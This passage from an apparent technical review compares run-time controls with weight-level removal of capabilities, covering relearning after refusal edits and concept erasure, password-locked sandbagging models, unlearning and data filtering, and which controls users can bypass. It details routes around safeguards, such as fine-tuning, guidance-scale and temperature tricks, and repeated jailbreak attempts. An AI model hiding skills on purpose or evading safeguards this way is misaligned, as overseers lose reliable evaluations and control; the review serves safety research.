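| Model | Original | After the edit | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then reinforcement learning | Original, then supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
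| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

By Glass and colleagues' measure, supervised fine-tuning reversed 69 percent of the edit's effect on average, and reinforcement learning reversed 2 percent. SOLAR seems to have recovered completely, but the same training also made the unedited SOLAR refuse more often. The last column allows a fairer comparison, between each edited model and its unedited version after the same fine-tuning. By that standard, the average recovery is 64 percent, ranging from 45 percent for Llama-3-8B to 86 percent for Qwen3-14B.

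Supervised fine-tuning restored refusals in some runs while restoring very little of dᵀW. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the length of dᵀW came back during training. In the supervised runs that restored refusals, the average was 1.0 percent and the maximum 1.9 percent. The average over all 20 runs was 0.4 percent, but that includes the runs in which the behaviour hardly changed.

Training changed the matrices about 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions. But the change barely resembled what the edit had removed, with an average cosine of 0.071, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one. In the example above, the edit removed the row (2, 1). Adding (0.2, 0.1) would restore a tenth of that row. Adding (−0.1, 0.2) would restore none of it, although the layer would also write along d again, in response to different inputs.

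Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works around the edit without reversing it, but they did not trace how. They think it likely that refusal no longer depends on d at all. Alternatively, it may now depend on the small new pattern along d. Projecting d out again after fine-tuning would help distinguish these possibilities, but they did not try this.

A built-in control may therefore stop working even though the edit is still in the weights, so a developer has to test the behaviour again after fine-tuning. Steering at run time has an advantage, because the developer can estimate a new direction from the fine-tuned model.

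It is less clear why the two kinds of training had such different effects. The supervised data contained refusals to copy, while reinforcement learning only scored harmful answers low. But the two also used different data and different numbers of steps, and Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method. They also did not vary the share of refusals in the data.

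They also tried the opposite kind of edit, which amplified a direction for short answers. When asked for a brief summary, the original models wrote 107.8 tokens on average and the edited models wrote 60.7. The edited models' average rose to 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning and was 59.4 after reinforcement learning. Unedited models still wrote 95.9 tokens after the same reinforcement learning, so the brevity came from the edit.

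Few examples in the supervised data pushed against short answers, which fits the idea that a behaviour returns where the data favour it, but the fit is weaker for individual models. The three Llama models kept the whole effect, while SOLAR's answers went from 72.1 tokens back to 128.2, slightly above their original length. Qwen3-14B lost about 70 percent of the effect, although that was only ten tokens. Glass and colleagues report no lengths for unedited models after supervised fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning alone may have made SOLAR wordier.

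The study covers two behaviours and one dataset for each kind of training, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters. Glass and colleagues expect their finding about the weights to hold under LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, but they did not test this. The supervised data contained refusals, so the models could have relearned some of the behaviour from those examples.

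### Image concepts after further training

The same doubt applies to *Erased or Dormant?*, in which Liu and Zhang (2025) trained image models on the concepts that had been erased from them. They started with versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD or UCE, two methods that change the weights, had erased one kind of object. The ten kinds of object were the same as in Pham and colleagues' recovery tests.

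Liu and Zhang tried two kinds of training. The first, personalisation, is a popular way to teach an image model a particular subject, such as the user's dog, from a few photographs. They used photographs of the erased object. The second, reverse guidance, trains the network towards a strengthened version of a prediction for the object's name instead of towards photographs. The table shows the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object, and the recovered fractions calculated from those percentages.

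| Erasure method | Original | After erasure | After personalisation | Recovered fraction | After reverse guidance | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 0.63 | 76.7 | 1.02 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 0.74 | 48.8 | 0.59 |

Training took only 500 steps for personalisation and about 200 for reverse guidance, and each timed run finished in under seven minutes on one graphics card. Results varied widely between objects. After UCE, personalisation raised the score for chain saws from 0 to 98.5 percent, above the original 77.3 percent, but lowered the score for golf balls from 68.5 to 15 percent.

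Personalisation is designed to teach models things they don't know, so a concept's return after personalisation is weak evidence that the model had kept it. Liu and Zhang did not run the same training on a model that had never learned the objects. In their results for painting styles, ESD lowered the images' average similarity to a description of the style from 0.219 to 0.093. Personalisation then raised it to 0.666, three times the original score, which suggests that the training taught the model more than ESD had removed.

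Reverse guidance brought the style score back to 0.217, almost exactly where it started. That looks much more like recovery, if the predictions came from the erased model itself. Liu and Zhang's description suggests they did, but the symbols in their formula leave it unclear. If the original model supplied the predictions, the training copied the concept back from it.

Li, Xiong and colleagues largely avoid the problem by training on something unrelated. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, then personalised each model for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog. A model can't learn to draw guns from photographs of a dog, so if guns return, it must have kept most of what it needed to draw them. The table shows the percentage of ordinary test prompts that produced the concept before and after this training.

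| Erasure method | Guns | Nudity | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 44 → 50 | 2 → 8 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 28 → 54 | 2 → 2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 → 30 | 52 → 83 | 32 → 40 |
| SPM | 22 → 24 | 44 → 58 | 42 → 50 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 2 → 30 | 2 → 8 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 12 → 14 | 8 → 10 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 4 |

Several of these rises, above all those for nudity, are too large to ignore, but others may be noise. Every score for guns and Van Gogh is a multiple of two, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so a rise of two points could come from a single picture. The results for adversarial prompts were also mixed. On one set, the success rate for nudity erased with Co-Erasing rose from 12 to 84 percent, while on the same kind of test for guns erased with ESD, it fell from 47 to 24 percent. Li, Xiong and colleagues give no scores for the unerased model, so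 recovered fractions cannot be calculated.

The erased concept may return partly because fine-tuning repairs the model in general. After the dog training, images from most of the treated models also matched unrelated prompts slightly better than before. If erasure had made a model worse at following prompts in general, training on anything might restore some of that ability, and the erased concept with it. But this could happen only if the concept were still in the weights. Consistent with this, Doshi and Stickland found that unrelated training restored knowledge in language models.

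Li, Xiong and colleagues' own method, SHACE, leaves 30 attention heads unchanged while it erases the concept. They reason that the outputs of certain heads tend to stay close to the original model's during later training, so an erasure that relies on changing those heads won't last. When they protected no heads, guns rose from 0 to 34 percent after the dog training, compared with 0 to 6 percent for SHACE. Protecting heads helped, but the choice of heads mattered less than the theory implies. Guns rose only from 2 to 4 percent with 30 random heads protected, and from 0 to 4 percent with the 30 least stable heads protected. SHACE's selected heads did better on one set of adversarial prompts, but mainly because fewer of those prompts worked before the dog training.

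When Li, Xiong and colleagues tripled the length of the dog training, guns stayed at 8 percent or less with SHACE. They acknowledge that neither their method nor the other methods can guarantee anything if someone trains the model on the erased concept itself.

### Hidden skills and a few demonstrations

Refusing a request and drawing a gun are simpler than most skills that worry developers of language models. Greenblatt and colleagues tested harder skills with password-locked models, which imitated a much weaker model when the password was missing. This hid their ability to write code, solve mathematics problems, find mistakes in code or answer MMLU questions. Most of these models had about 7 billion parameters.

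A single demonstration was often enough for the tasks with long answers, and 512 worked little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple choice, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution gives the model more information than the letter of a multiple-choice option and is harder to memorise.

Unlocking also spread between subjects. Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, how far unlocking spread depended on the subject. But training on an area the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

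Skills hidden by these locks may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, because the researchers added the locks to models that were already trained. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models with the lock from the start. On a toy task of applying functions in sequence, unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned the task before being locked, though the total was still small.

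Later work and Le and colleagues' comparison with activation edits have both confirmed that fine-tuning can undo password locks, but it doesn't always succeed with few examples. Niyigaba and colleagues tried it on two password-locked versions of Mistral. Fine-tuning all the weights brought average accuracy to only 28.2 and 17.8 percent, with large differences between trials of the first version. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 57.8 and 51.4 percent, so the skill was available even though fine-tuning had not recovered it. Training small adjustments to selected attention heads, with the same number of demonstrations, reached 52.3 and 51.6 percent.

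The failure is less surprising if these models resemble those of Greenblatt and colleagues, who needed hundreds of examples for multiple-choice questions. Their result also means that a skill's failure to return after light fine-tuning is poor evidence that the skill is gone.

### Teaching or recovery

The main objection to all these experiments is that training may teach a skill again instead of uncovering it. The small number of demonstrations doesn't answer this objection, because a model that already programs fairly well might improve by copying the style or format of a single solution.

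Greenblatt and colleagues provide better evidence. They fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, which was weaker than the locked models were with the password. The fine-tuned models outperformed Llama-7B, so they couldn't have copied the extra ability from it, though they often remained far below their performance with the password.

They also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, marking each attempt only as right or wrong. This recovered most of the hidden skill for code and for finding mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated one so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The marks contain no solutions, but one of the methods used 32,000 attempts (50 rounds of 640), which is enough practice for the model to learn some of the skill rather than only recover it.

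Testing for removal requires a comparison with a model that never had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues' design includes a rough, unintended version of this comparison. They had fine-tuned the weak models on good answers to a tenth of the problems (about 380 for code and 1,540 for MMLU) so that the models would attempt the tasks at all. These models remained much weaker, while the locked models recovered most of their coding ability from one demonstration and most of their MMLU score from a few hundred. For MMLU, the weak model, Pythia-7B, was about the same size as the locked one. The comparison is still loose, because Pythia models are less capable in general and might have learned more slowly whether or not they had once had the skill.

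*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses a different control, models with no suppressed ability. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on certain tests, and another team had to identify which ones. When it was allowed to train the models, the second team fine-tuned each one on a single correct answer from a test, then measured how much its score on that test changed.

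This training fully restored the performance of both underperforming models, each with 70 billion parameters. But some honest models improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and another, which the team used for reference, gained 10 points on a reasoning test. So a model that isn't hiding anything can still gain about ten points. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which would tend to exaggerate every gain. Even with training allowed, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

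Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score by more than it lost through suppression. One of the underperforming models scored 13 points higher on a hacking test when it received its password. Training it on a single demonstration raised its score by about 35 points, so most of that gain can't have come from restoring the suppressed ability.

Tic-tac-toe was the clearest case of teaching, because most of the models won almost every game after one demonstration, whether or not they had been hiding any ability. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

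The two underperforming models also differed in how far the effect of training spread. One underperformed on many tests, and training it on most of them raised its scores on the others. The other underperformed only on the hacking test, and training on other tests left its hacking score almost unchanged. Unlocking spread only among tests that the lock had covered, which fits Greenblatt and colleagues' result for areas they had never locked. This spread is evidence that training recovered existing abilities rather than taught new ones, because a worked science problem doesn't teach hacking. But Taylor and colleagues found that training on a programming problem raised the honest reference model's reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training on the reasoning test itself. Gains on a different task therefore don't prove recovery unless they are clearly larger than an honest model's gains.

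None of these studies gives the same demonstrations to two models of the same size and general ability, one with a suppressed skill and one that never learned it. Roland and colleagues' models, trained with and without selected subjects, would make such a test possible. A researcher could project a subject out of the weights of a model that had learned it, then count how many examples that model and the model trained without the subject each need to reach the same score.

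## Do methods that change the weights remove more?

A model can't lose a capability unless its weights change, but most weight changes don't remove one. A developer could train an image model to draw a house whenever the prompt mentions a church, and the model might still contain everything it needs to draw churches. Lu and colleagues call this avoidance, because the prompt no longer leads to the concept. They call it destruction when the model can hardly produce the concept from any starting point.

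A single picture doesn't show whether the model has lost a concept or only links the word to something else. If it draws a house in response to "church", either could be true. Lu and colleagues point out that even an intact model draws something coherent when given a string of random letters.

### Ways to erase a concept from an image model

The quickest methods calculate new weights directly, without training. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call these closed-form edits. They change the matrices that bring the text into the cross-attention layers, so that the vector for an unwanted concept produces what a harmless vector used to produce. Let W be the old matrix, c the unwanted vector, with length one, and t the harmless vector. The smallest change that does this is

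W' = W + (Wt − Wc)cᵀ

For the input c, the new matrix gives Wc + Wt − Wc = Wt, as intended. For an input u at right angles to c, cᵀu is zero and the output is still Wu. If such a vector also makes the network draw the concept, the edit doesn't prevent it. UCE, a widely used method of this kind, adds terms that protect other concepts. RECE repeats the edit on vectors that still make the network draw the concept.

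The same formula suggests how an edit can reveal its target. The difference between the two matrices contains c, so anyone with both versions of the model can look for words whose vectors match the difference. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a search based on this principle to identify the erased concepts in seconds and estimate how many there are, without generating a picture.

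Other methods train the network. ESD uses guidance to set a training target that steers the model away from the concept's name, so it resembles a negative prompt written into the weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains the denoising network more broadly. Gradient ascent, the opposite of ordinary training, adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the concept. According to Lizzo and Heck, this method is unstable in large language models and often damages unrelated abilities.

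The task vector method first trains a copy of the model to be better at the concept, then moves the original the opposite way:

new weights = original weights − λ × (copy's weights − original weights)

where λ sets the strength. STEREO uses adversarial training: it searches for prompts that still produce the concept, then trains the model against them.

### Tests that disagree

Lu and colleagues used these methods to erase ten kinds of object and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The original model scored 78.0. The learned embedding is an input vector that the researchers searched for to bring the concept back. In the completion tests, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The last column gives the score for other concepts,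 which the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
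| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

No single test is enough to judge these methods. All seven succeed when tested with the concept's name alone, but their results differ with a learned embedding, which returns UCE almost to its original score. For RECE, adversarial text prompts brought the concept back in only 7.2 percent of images, close to the 6.5 percent for gradient ascent, but a learned embedding brought it back in 58.2 percent. STEREO held up well until the edited model received a picture that was already one-fifth finished. The task vector model resisted the learned embedding but could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably.

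Some of these scores may overstate how much of the concept remains in the model. A half-finished picture comes from the original model and may already contain much of the concept, and Lu and colleagues didn't run the test on a model that had never learned the concept. In the noise test, they made several images and kept the one closest to the concept, which raises the score.

The inpainting test, in which the model fills in a missing region of a picture, is the hardest to interpret. The classifier judged the whole picture, including the part left visible, so even the gradient ascent model scored 61.7 percent, compared with 69.1 for UCE and 77.7 for the original. Measuring similarity to the concept only inside the missing region avoids this problem, but the results don't match the other tests well. ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent on this measure (23.9 and 24.8, against 29.5 for the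 original model), although the concept came back far more often in ESD-u's images than in gradient ascent's when the researchers used a learned embedding, a half-finished picture or added noise.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models generated in place of the concept as the erasure got stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one neighbouring concept, while both versions of ESD gave more varied images. This fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance. After destruction, the prompt still guides the model to the same region, where it generates the nearest thing it can, whereas after avoidance the prompt doesn't guide it anywhere in particular. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

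Methods that resist recovery also damage the rest of the model. The gradient ascent model produced recognisable images of unrelated concepts 52.2 percent of the time, compared with 75.0 percent for UCE. This general damage alone can't explain the loss of the erased concept, because the rate for that concept fell much further, to 0.6 percent.

### Relearning in language models

Language models have the same problem, but their developers usually judge unlearning by how fast fine-tuning restores the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed.

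Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They counted how many training steps each model needed to score over 60 percent on the biology questions in WMDP. The untreated model started at 48.2 percent and needed 10 steps at the fastest training speed they tried. The nine treated models started between 20 and 34 percent and needed 20 to 66 steps. TAR, which its developers had designed to resist this kind of training, needed the most steps.

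At the slowest training speed, seven of the nine treated models hadn't reached 60 percent after 510 steps, while the untreated model reached it in 93. A tester who tried only that speed would have concluded that most of these methods work. This may help explain why, according to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when outside researchers test them.

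Comparisons are also misleading when the models start from different scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods after they have suppressed the knowledge equally. Its own method still led to lower accuracy after retraining than the others did, so its advantage didn't come merely from a lower starting score.

The best recent result comes from *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which updates each weight matrix as a whole during unlearning instead of entry by entry. The test measured how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can reproduce the rest. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten data, models treated with one version of the method still scored close to a model that had never seen any of that data, which is the standard for removal. The retraining was light, though, and a larger or better chosen set of examples might bring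 back more.

### Models that never saw the material

A developer can avoid having to remove knowledge by keeping it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 or 9 percent of the total. They found no loss of general ability.

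They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models treated after training with existing methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles was an even more informative test, because it quickly undid circuit-breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all. Unrelated text can bring back suppressed knowledge, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

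The filtered models stood out only after retraining. Before that, circuit-breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but slightly less when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The second format is more reliable, because always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of the original biology questions right.

Filtered models could also answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The prompt supplies the knowledge, so this isn't recovery, but it matters to an operator whose model can search the web. Circuit-breaking prevented these answers, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together.

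Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more finely, hiding individual medical tokens and leaving the rest of each document in place. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents was much less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

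They also fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model treated with RMU, but the one trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering therefore had a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The subject may be part of the reason, since medicine comes up in passing in all kinds of documents, while details of dangerous pathogens are rarer. The two studies also differed in which treatments they compared with filtering.

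Negative guidance depends on a model's knowledge of the subject, but refusal seems to need much less. A model that can say little about a subject may still recognise it well enough to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that a probe could distinguish medical from other tokens in the filtered models almost as well as in the unfiltered one. After the same refusal training, the model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often.

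Filtering requires a developer to label the training data and train the model again. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a compromise that trains the model to store knowledge of the unwanted subject in designated weights, which the developer can later remove. It reports that this method balanced forgetting and retained ability better than filtering did, and that it resisted fine-tuning, which ordinary unlearning did not. The method needs extra computing power, and the developer still has to choose the subject before training.

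### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a model that behaves as though it lacks a skill really lacks it. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

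When they trained all three on Korean, the new network learned it about as slowly as the English model, and the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the missing skills were multiplication and division. A model can therefore behave like one that never learned a skill and still retain some of that skill, and no test of its ordinary outputs could have revealed the difference. The new network does meet the standard for removal on this test.

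In practice, a developer doesn't have a model to copy that completely lacks the unwanted skill. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and trained a new network to copy its outputs. The copies relearned the skill more slowly than the models they had copied, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Copying worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor, as with a version of RMU that left the model with only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on the skills it was meant to lose.

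Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the scale of the noise. The damaged network then learns to copy the outputs of the suppressed one. Higher values of α gave more resistance and took more computing power. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power and labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

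The results were less impressive on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed relearning on the hazardous-knowledge questions but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.9 points on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, because they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

This procedure might also remove capabilities that a run-time control suppresses. The new network learns only from the first model's outputs, so it shouldn't matter whether the suppression is in that model's weights or comes from a system prompt or a steering vector. Lee and colleagues did not test this. Any forbidden knowledge that the control failed to suppress would also enter the new network's training data.

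### Resistance without removal, and removal without resistance

So far, the main evidence of removal has been slow relearning. Two results from related groups of researchers show that one can occur without the other.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues made a model hard to retrain without removing anything from it. Their method, SpecDef, stretches some of the weights and adds layers that cancel the stretching, so the outputs stay practically the same. Fine-tuning then makes the model break down unless the steps are too small to have any effect. With enough stretching, retraining failed at every step size they tried, while general knowledge scores moved by less than a point. A model could therefore resist retraining and still have its hazardous knowledge.

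They also proved that such protection has a limit. Someone who understands the defence can reduce a stretching factor of M to its k-th root by making the model at most about k times larger. If k is 4, a factor of 10,000 falls to 10. The defender can make M enormous, but the increase in model size needed to undo it grows only with the logarithm of M. The proof covers a broad class of defences, but only those that work by slowing training, and it relies on some technical assumptions about the network.

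Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show conversely that a model can lose all its information about a task and still relearn it at once. Suppose the input x is either −1 or 1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs a·x. At a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer, though the input still contains all of it. The error is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so a single training step of size 1 sets a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

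An experiment with a very small BERT model shows how this can mislead a tester. After researchers scrubbed a skill from the model, relearning it took 252 steps on average. A model that had never trained on the skill took 75 steps to learn it. Judged by relearning speed alone, the scrubbed model more than met the standard for removal. But when the researchers rewrote one scrubbed model in a different form with identical outputs, its relearning time fell from 280 steps to 25. A fair comparison would have to test each model in the form in which it learns fastest.

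The same objection applies to filtered models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues fine-tuned the models from O'Brien and colleagues on some of the biology questions for 293 steps. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, in an equivalent form | 69.3 | 54.0 |

They conclude that the filtered models' resistance was an artefact of how the weights were written. The scores in the first column support this, but a model can raise them by memorising answers. On the held-back questions, the gap only shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0. They also left the unfiltered model in its original form, although another form might have helped it too. And the experiment doesn't bear on fine-tuning on unrelated text, which brought nothing back in the filtered models. Filtering probably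 keeps knowledge out, but the 10,000-step figure doesn't reliably measure how long it would take to put that knowledge back.

### How far run-time controls fall short

The recovered fraction allows a rough comparison of methods for image models. For objects, Pham and colleagues' search recovered 0.97 of the lost score under a negative prompt and 1.03 under Safe Latent Diffusion. By Lu and colleagues' figures, the learned embedding recovered 0.91 for UCE, 0.84 for ESD-x, 0.73 for RECE, 0.40 for ESD-u, 0.08 for STEREO, 0.05 for task vectors and 0.00 for gradient ascent. The studies used different searches and slightly different concepts, so small differences mean little. But UCE, a closed-form edit to the weights, resisted this kind of search hardly better than guidance did, while the destructive methods blocked nearly all of the recovery.

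A run-time control offers no protection for a language model that anyone can download. An attacker needs tens or hundreds more training steps to restore a capability after unlearning, and more still if the training data was filtered. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training material to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. *Open Technical Problems* found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release.

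The gap is narrower for someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model. Circuit-breaking was about as effective as filtering until someone retrained the model, which suggests that suppressing knowledge can sometimes work as well as never teaching it, if users can't access the weights. But circuit-breaking also changes the weights, and none of these studies tested a run-time control alongside a filtered model. In Thaker and colleagues' comparison, a system prompt lowered hazardous biology scores by less than half as much as RMU did.

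Removing knowledge also has little advantage where the unwanted behaviour doesn't depend on that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data, and examples in the prompt could still bring out harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can learn these tendencies from almost any text, so there may be no specific text for a developer to remove.

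## When is suppression enough?

A developer who keeps a model's weights private may not need to remove a capability from them. Suppression is enough if the people who might misuse the capability cannot bypass the control or switch it off. Whether they can do either depends on their access to the model. The table covers four kinds of access and assumes that the operator applies the control at run time, outside the weights.

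| Access | Negative guidance | System prompt | Activation steering | Attention manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | On, but some wording gets past it | On, but the user's text competes with it | On, little tested against determined users | On, little tested against determined users |
| Text and sampling options | Off if the user controls the guidance scale or the negative prompt | On, unless the user can write it | On | On |
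| Fine-tuning a hosted model | On, but the description may lose its link to the concept | On, but training can teach the model to ignore it | On, but the vector may no longer fit | On, but the chosen heads may no longer fit |
| Holding the weights | Off if the holder wishes | Off if the holder wishes | Off if the holder wishes | Off if the holder wishes |

### Users who send text or change settings

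Someone who can only send text has to defeat the controls while they are running. Older and smaller models often let a user's message override the system prompt, but the best models now rarely do. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers tried to make Astra disobey its operator's instructions, and it kept following them 99.99 percent of the time.

Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 matters if a user can automate attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 percent. In OpenAI's tests with attackers who adapt over a conversation, the attacker has a budget of attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help every time.

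On a hosted service, the operator can also watch for repeated attempts. Suppose a harmful project needs ten separate answers and each request has a one in ten chance of getting past the safeguards. The user would need 100 requests on average, and 90 of them would fail where the operator could see them. For biological weapons, OpenAI similarly worries less about a single answer getting through because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, and it can ban the account in the meantime.

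This argument fails if one jailbreak works on every request, so OpenAI searches especially hard for these universal jailbreaks. It also fails when a single output is harmful by itself, such as a fake nude image of a real person.

Sampling options matter most for negative guidance. The rule for a negative prompt was n + w(p − n), where p is the prediction for the user's prompt, n the prediction for the unwanted description and w the guidance scale. At w = 1, the n terms cancel, so a user who can set the scale to 1 can switch the control off. Safe Latent Diffusion doesn't have this weakness, because it subtracts a separate safety term. In the earlier example, p = (1, 1), n = (0, 1) and the empty-prompt prediction is (0, 0). At a scale of 1, the negative prompt gives (1, 1), while Safe Latent Diffusion gives (1, 0) with the safety term at full weight and no momentum. An operator who relies on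 a negative prompt therefore has to set a minimum scale above 1 and add its own description to whatever the user types in the negative prompt box.

Sampling options can make a language model's rare answers more common without changing its system prompt, steering vector or attention weights. One option, temperature (T), raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T, so doubling T from 1 to 2 turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 1 to 32. The software then picks tokens that these controls had made unlikely more frequently, even though the controls still act on the model. Very high temperatures make the text incoherent, which limits how useful this is.

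### Customers who train the model and people who hold the weights

A provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model still runs the software, so it can keep all four controls on. But fine-tuning changes the model they act on. Niyigaba and colleagues found that it can undo much of a system prompt's effect while the prompt is still in place. The provider would have fitted a steering vector or a choice of attention heads to the original model, so it would need to check them again on each customer's version. Negative guidance could fail if fine-tuning broke the link between a concept and its name, as unlearning did in Shin and colleagues' models, but whether ordinary customer fine-tuning does this is an open question.

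Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the controls. A developer can build a control into the weights, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues write that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes. They distinguish accidental misuse from deliberate attacks. Resistance to retraining may be enough to stop someone from weakening a safeguard by accident, even if a skilled attacker could get around it. The developer also can't repair or withdraw a control in copies people have already downloaded.

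A hosted model would be in the same position if its weights were stolen. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved weights and restricts access to them, and any safeguard outside the weights depends on those protections.

### What operators gain from reversible controls

Anthropic offers one set of weights under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's safeguards rely on classifiers that detect risky requests, and OpenAI combines classifiers with trained refusals. Like conditioning-channel controls, these safeguards leave the capability in the weights. Anthropic can therefore suppress it for the public and still offer it to approved organisations. But the safeguards are not conditioning-channel controls themselves,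 so their success rates don't measure how well steering or negative prompts work.

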